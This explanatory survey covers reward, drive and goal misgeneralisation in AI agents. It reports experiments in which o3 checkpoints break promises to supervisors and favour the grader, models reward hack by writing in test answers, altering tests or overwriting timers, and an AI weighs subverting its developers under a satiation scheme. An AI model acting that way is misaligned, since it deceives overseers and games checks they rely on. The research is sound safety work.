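The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

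| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing, but kept it nearly every time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate, possibly because they made honesty more prominent. The gap between the two sets was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

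Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose motives they thought they knew: three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version showed the largest gaps in favour of the party it had learned to please. However, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, especially as its gaps had moved towards users, but the method still did not recover the intended answer in this case.

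The second check used models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks where they could get rewards by altering the tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, but Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b developed the stronger tendency to reward hack. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to alter tests.

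The gap still depends on how well a model learns the documents and recalls them while working. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the recipe doesn't work well for that model. They considered whether late o3 checkpoints learned the documents better or had more time to recall them, and concluded that neither adequately explained the rise. Fine-tuning might also change a model in other ways, and a future model might notice that somebody had planted the belief.

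Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence of a rise comes from one training run. Differences between the documents about the grader and those about its rivals could also bias the size of a gap, but could not easily bias its change between checkpoints. The gap shows whose preference the model follows, but not how much the model would sacrifice for the grader's approval, since it gives up almost nothing by using one style of code instead of another. The gap also doesn't show whether approval is the model's final aim or a means to something else. The researchers did not vary the size of the promised reward, so the results cannot show whether a bigger reward produces a bigger gap.

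### What each method measures

| Method | What the experimenter records | What it shows about drive | What can look like drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Unrewarded attempts before the agent stops | Persistence | Slow learning, a frozen policy, poor alternatives |
| Devaluation | Fall in pursuit after the outcome loses its worth | Whether pursuit depends on the outcome's present worth | Habit, or failure to notice the change |
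| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | How much better than chance a goal predicts the agent's actions, in nats | Reliability of choice | Skill, a hard or long task, consistent avoidance of the goal |
| Trade-offs | The cost at which half the choices switch | Accepted cost | Role-play, the wording of the prompt, safety training |
| Grader gap | Difference in behaviour between two copies with opposite beliefs | Whether the grader's preference prevails over a rival's | Better recall of the documents, side effects of fine-tuning |

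## What reward sizes imply for design and for judging motives

An agent rewarded for reaching a coin may learn to pursue the coin, the reward itself, or something else that always accompanied both during training. The size of the reward has little effect on which of these it learns to pursue. Engineers therefore can't rely on a larger reward to produce the aim they want, and people can infer little about a trained agent's aims from the size of the reward.

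### What a reward does to a policy

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents will not usually come to pursue reward as their main aim. The argument covers methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. After action a in state s, the basic update is

θ ← θ + η A ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's weights, η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. The last term is the change in the weights that raises the action's probability fastest. The reward affects the update only through A, which lengthens, shortens or reverses the step.

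Suppose a policy has one weight, θ, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). When θ is 0, this probability is 50 per cent and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update with an advantage of 1 raises the probability to 51.2 per cent, and one with an advantage of 10 raises it to 62.2 per cent. The policy does not need to represent reward for either update to happen.

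Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but withdrew the claim in November 2022 because it is not true in general. The gradient depends on which weights would make the action more likely, and these may not be the weights that caused it. Turner's revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Training an agent with rewards might not make it seek reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting litter in a bin, the updates strengthen the robot's responses to litter, because its decisions concern litter. The updates could strengthen button-seeking only if the robot had already acted on some representation of the button. If the robot learns about the button later, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to pursue something other than tidying.

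A common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek goals and agents that seek red things.

Turner also concludes that a reward does not express how good an outcome is. This is true of a single update, where a reward of 10 only produces a longer step than a reward of 1. But relative rewards still determine which policy is optimal, and an agent that explores enough can learn that policy, as the delivery robot could. Turner replies that the theorems guaranteeing this require far more exploration than a real-world agent could survive.

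### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its abilities but pursued the wrong goal.

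A coin worth 1,000 would probably have made no difference, since running right and seeking the coin earn the same return on every training level. A toy policy shows why the agent might learn the wrong one. Suppose its tendency to go right is

w₀ + w₁x

where x is a faint signal from the coin, 0.1 if the coin is to the right and −0.1 if it is to the left. If both weights start at zero and the coin is always to the right in training, w₀ grows ten times as fast as w₁, because each weight changes in proportion to its input. Once the weights reach 6 and 0.6, the agent goes right more than 99.7 per cent of the time wherever the coin is. A larger reward enlarges both updates equally, so the ratio stays at ten to one.

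Changing the levels works better. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. In the toy policy, running right when the coin is to the left has a negative advantage, which lowers w₀ and raises w₁. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere.

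Engineers can also choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this in a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner. Choosing levels by regret sometimes prevented goal misgeneralization even when the other training levels placed the cheese only near that corner, whereas training on a fixed mix of levels gave low returns.

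The CoinRun agent may not have detected the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two supervisors to decide when such an agent should hand control to an expert. A supervisor given the game's image handed over control 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal features did so 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that those features do not capture the coin. The evidence is indirect, because handing over control near ledges worked well and may have been easier to learn.

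Another game from Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent can be driven to pursue something that never earned it a reward. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although picking up keys had never earned a reward and collecting them all only delayed the reward for opening chests.

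These agents are good evidence that reward need not become an agent's aim, but they are weak evidence about language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

### Whether capable models pursue reward

Turner has since accepted that this difference matters, and in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) no longer endorses the argument that reasoning about reward would appear too late in training for reward to become a main aim. A language model can reason about reward from the start, so training can strengthen that reasoning.

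The 2022 essay itself suggests another way a model could come to seek reward. If a model trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each skill helps with only some of them, but reasoning about reward might help with all of them. Critics of the essay add that PPO could train a network that does its own planning, and the planner might aim at reward even though PPO only adjusts weights. Both arguments show that reward-seeking is possible, but not how likely it is.

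By 2025, language models were often "reward hacking", for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Many readers took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. Turner replied that such models exploit a badly specified task, which is different from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic tried in an experiment to lead Claude gradually towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner also warned against taking a model's written reasoning literally, because "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well".

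One commenter on Turner's 2025 post suggested a middle position, that models such as OpenAI's o3 may pursue "solving the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the tests, which is closer to what training rewards than to what people intended. Another commenter thought that models might well pursue literal reward, just as people become addicted to drugs. The table shows how three kinds of model would behave if each consistently pursued its aim.

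| Opportunity | Pursues the intended task | Pursues passing the checks | Pursues the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the expected test answers into the program | Solves the problem | Writes in the answers | Writes in the answers |
| Follow the grader's preference over the user's | Follows the user | Follows the grader | Follows the grader |
| Overwrite the reward number and leave the task undone | Does the task | Passes the checks | Overwrites the number |

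Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model that reliably overwrites the stored reward number. A model would refute this if it chose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings, and did so by interfering with the signal. People who expect models to try to pass the checks predict more cheating and more attention to graders as training continues, but not necessarily any interest in the stored number.

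Reward hacking therefore does not settle the dispute. The grader-gap experiments with o3 are more informative because they changed the model's beliefs about its grader but not the task. The growing gap is evidence against the view that the model simply pursued the intended task, but it does not show whether the model pursued the checks or the signal.

Some cases are hard to classify. A model told to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One commenter considered this tampering with the reward, while another replied that the timer was only an input to the reward function, like a camera. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) proposes separating cases where training reinforces unwanted behaviour because it scores highly from cases where a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, which can happen even after training has ended.

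If a model pursues the reward signal, developers need above all to protect the signal and the reward function. If it pursues something that merely accompanied reward in training, protecting the signal will not help, but more varied training tasks might. Another suggestion from the discussion is that models have not learned to maximise reward because coding rewards are usually pass or fail. Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model with pass/fail rewards and others with graded rewards, then comparing their grader gaps.

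### Putting a ceiling on reward

A designer can keep an agent from pursuing something without limit by making each further unit worth less. Suppose the delivery robot earns 0.5 for its first parcel of the day, 0.25 for the second, and half the previous reward for each one after that. Its total can never reach 1. If each trip also carries a penalty of 0.05 for disturbing people, and discounting is negligible, the best policy is to stop after four parcels, because the fifth earns only 0.031. With a constant reward of 0.5 per parcel, the best policy would be to keep delivering indefinitely.

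The ceiling has to apply to the total, because an agent that can collect a small reward repeatedly may earn more from it than from completing the task, as happened with the checkpoint bonus.

The main objection to capping reward is that a cap does not necessarily limit effort. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of reaching the maximum reward can still gain by raising that chance to 99.9 per cent, perhaps by checking its work endlessly or stopping anyone from interfering. The gain is small, but the agent will pursue it unless the actions needed carry a larger penalty.

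The experimental evidence on reward ceilings is also discouraging. A ceiling did not keep most of Metoyer's agents on task when they had a free button, and in Wang's household game GRPO magnified a tightly capped bonus. A ceiling can make a bad policy less valuable, but an engineer still has to check that the agent learns the better policy and that the algorithm does not rescale the capped reward.

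### Normalisation and exchange rates

Normalising each objective separately, as GDPO does, stops large rewards from dominating and modestly improved on GRPO in tool calling. But it can erase differences in reward size that the engineer intended.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to each of two prompts. On one prompt, a single answer breaks a minor safety rule and gets a reward of −0.1. On the other, a single answer breaks a serious rule and gets −100. All the other answers get 0. Normalising rewards within each group of eight gives both offending answers an advantage of −2.65. A larger weight on safety would scale both advantages equally, so it could not restore the difference. Dividing all the safety rewards by the same number instead would preserve it.

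Before training, an engineer can also check what trade-offs the rewards imply. The warehouse robot earned 100 for each shelf it tidied and −1 for each near miss, so, ignoring discounting, its best policy would risk up to 100 near misses to tidy one more shelf. If the engineer thinks a near miss is as bad as leaving 1,000 shelves untidy, the penalty for each near miss should be 100,000. After training, the engineer can test whether the robot's behaviour matches the intended trade-off by giving it choices in which tidying a shelf involves different numbers of near misses.

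A robot may struggle to learn from the right ratio, however, because it might learn to stand still to avoid such a large penalty, as some of the simulated arms did. The engineer might have to train it in a safe simulation first, or forbid dangerous actions instead of penalising them.

Checking ratios also cannot reveal an outcome that the engineer forgot to include. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if increasing its expected return can never reduce the expected true return. The paper shows that a substitute made by leaving terms out of the true reward usually does not meet this definition. If the warehouse reward ignores broken goods, for example, a fast, careless policy can score better than a slow, careful one even when every listed ratio is right.

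### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

If training has already produced an unwanted drive, developers could satisfy it instead of trying to remove it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give an AI whatever it wants that they can easily provide, so long as nobody catches it undermining them. People who are not hungry have less reason to steal food and can concentrate on other things. Similarly, an AI with a guaranteed high score might have less reason to cheat and might do better work on tasks whose results people cannot easily check, such as safety research.

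The developers would first have to find out how much is enough:

1. They give the AI a real task and choose a neutral outcome for cases in which they catch it misbehaving.
2. They offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment S and a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome it most wants, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
3. They adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent.
4. In later work they pay S whenever the AI appears to cooperate, with an optional bonus for good performance.

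If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and its favourite cheap outcome is worth 1, then S is worth 0.99. An AI with only cheap preferences would gain by subverting its developers only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that they would keep rewarding it. That threshold is about 89 per cent if the AI is 90 per cent confident, but only about 50 per cent if it is 50 per cent confident, so the scheme depends heavily on the AI's trust in its developers.

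Redwood Research discusses several objections to trying to satisfy an AI's preferences. The AI might conceal its preferences or have ones too ambitious to satisfy with few resources. If 90 per cent of its motivation took few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent were a desire for power, satisfying the first part could leave the desire for power in control. A satisfied AI might also put in less effort, and training it to work harder could make it more difficult to satisfy.

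Another weakness of the comparison with hunger is that animals have mechanisms that make food less appealing after a meal, whereas a network trained without variation in need may have learned nothing similar. Promising it full reward could therefore leave its habits unchanged. Redwood Research accepts that some reward hacking is probably ingrained in this way.

So far there is almost no evidence for the proposal. In two small trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It rejected both options in one trial and chose a charitable donation in the other, where a mistake in the prompt had made the donation at least as good as the alternative. A better test would compare reward hacking and effort on the same tasks with and without satiation, in models whose tendency to seek reward had already been measured.

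### When to stop shaping desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, considers another intervention, stopping reward from changing an agent's desires. His argument concerns hypothetical systems that plan with a model of the world and separately learn which plans are desirable. With enough training, their desires would closely match the reward function, including its mistakes. A system rewarded for human approval might learn to force people to approve.

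Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Setting the learning rate for desires to zero would prevent further changes, however large the later rewards were. But stopping too early, or under-sculpting, leaves desires that depend on the accidents of early training. Those desires may also effectively change as the system learns more. For example, if it had learned to value "human flourishing", new technology could create situations where its understanding of the phrase no longer matched what people meant.

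Byrnes thinks selective pauses are more promising than stopping all updates at once. In his theory of human compassion, people learn to recognise others' feelings mainly when others are present, and do not unlearn this when they are alone. This is a hypothesis, and he does not claim to have a general solution. Some readers also think he underestimates how well current language models extend human moral judgements to new cases. Pausing also cannot supply information that training lacks. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from its ordinary training levels, and stopping earlier would not have given it the missing information about the coin.

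### Whether reward or drive indicates welfare

Brian Tomasik argued in the 2014 paper *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that reinforcement learning agents have very small but nonzero ethical importance, because their learning resembles reward and punishment learning in animals and sentience may come in degrees. He argued that even someone who thinks a system is either conscious or not should give some probability to these agents having experiences that matter.

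This is a reason for some caution, but it does not make reward a measure of welfare. As in the shortest-path example, agents trained with penalties and agents trained with positive rewards can behave identically. Advantages are no better as a measure, because under GRPO they add up to zero in every group, whether the model solves most of its problems or hardly any.

In animals, drive corresponds more closely to "wanting" than to "liking", so researchers look for several kinds of evidence together. In 2021, Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed eight criteria for octopuses, crabs and their relatives, including pain receptors, trade-offs between threats and rewards, and signs that an injured animal values painkillers. If a crab meets many of these criteria, that is reasonable evidence that it feels pain, because it has a body that can be injured and has not learned its responses from human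 descriptions.

A language model has learned from many such descriptions, so its choices in games about pain are much weaker evidence. Evidence from inside the model could help, but the "pain" pattern that Tagliabue and colleagues found does not yet provide it. Redwood Research gives possible moral obligations to AI as one reason to satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources. A small chance that a model has welfare may be enough to justify a small precaution, but not to justify assuming that a larger reward makes the model better off.
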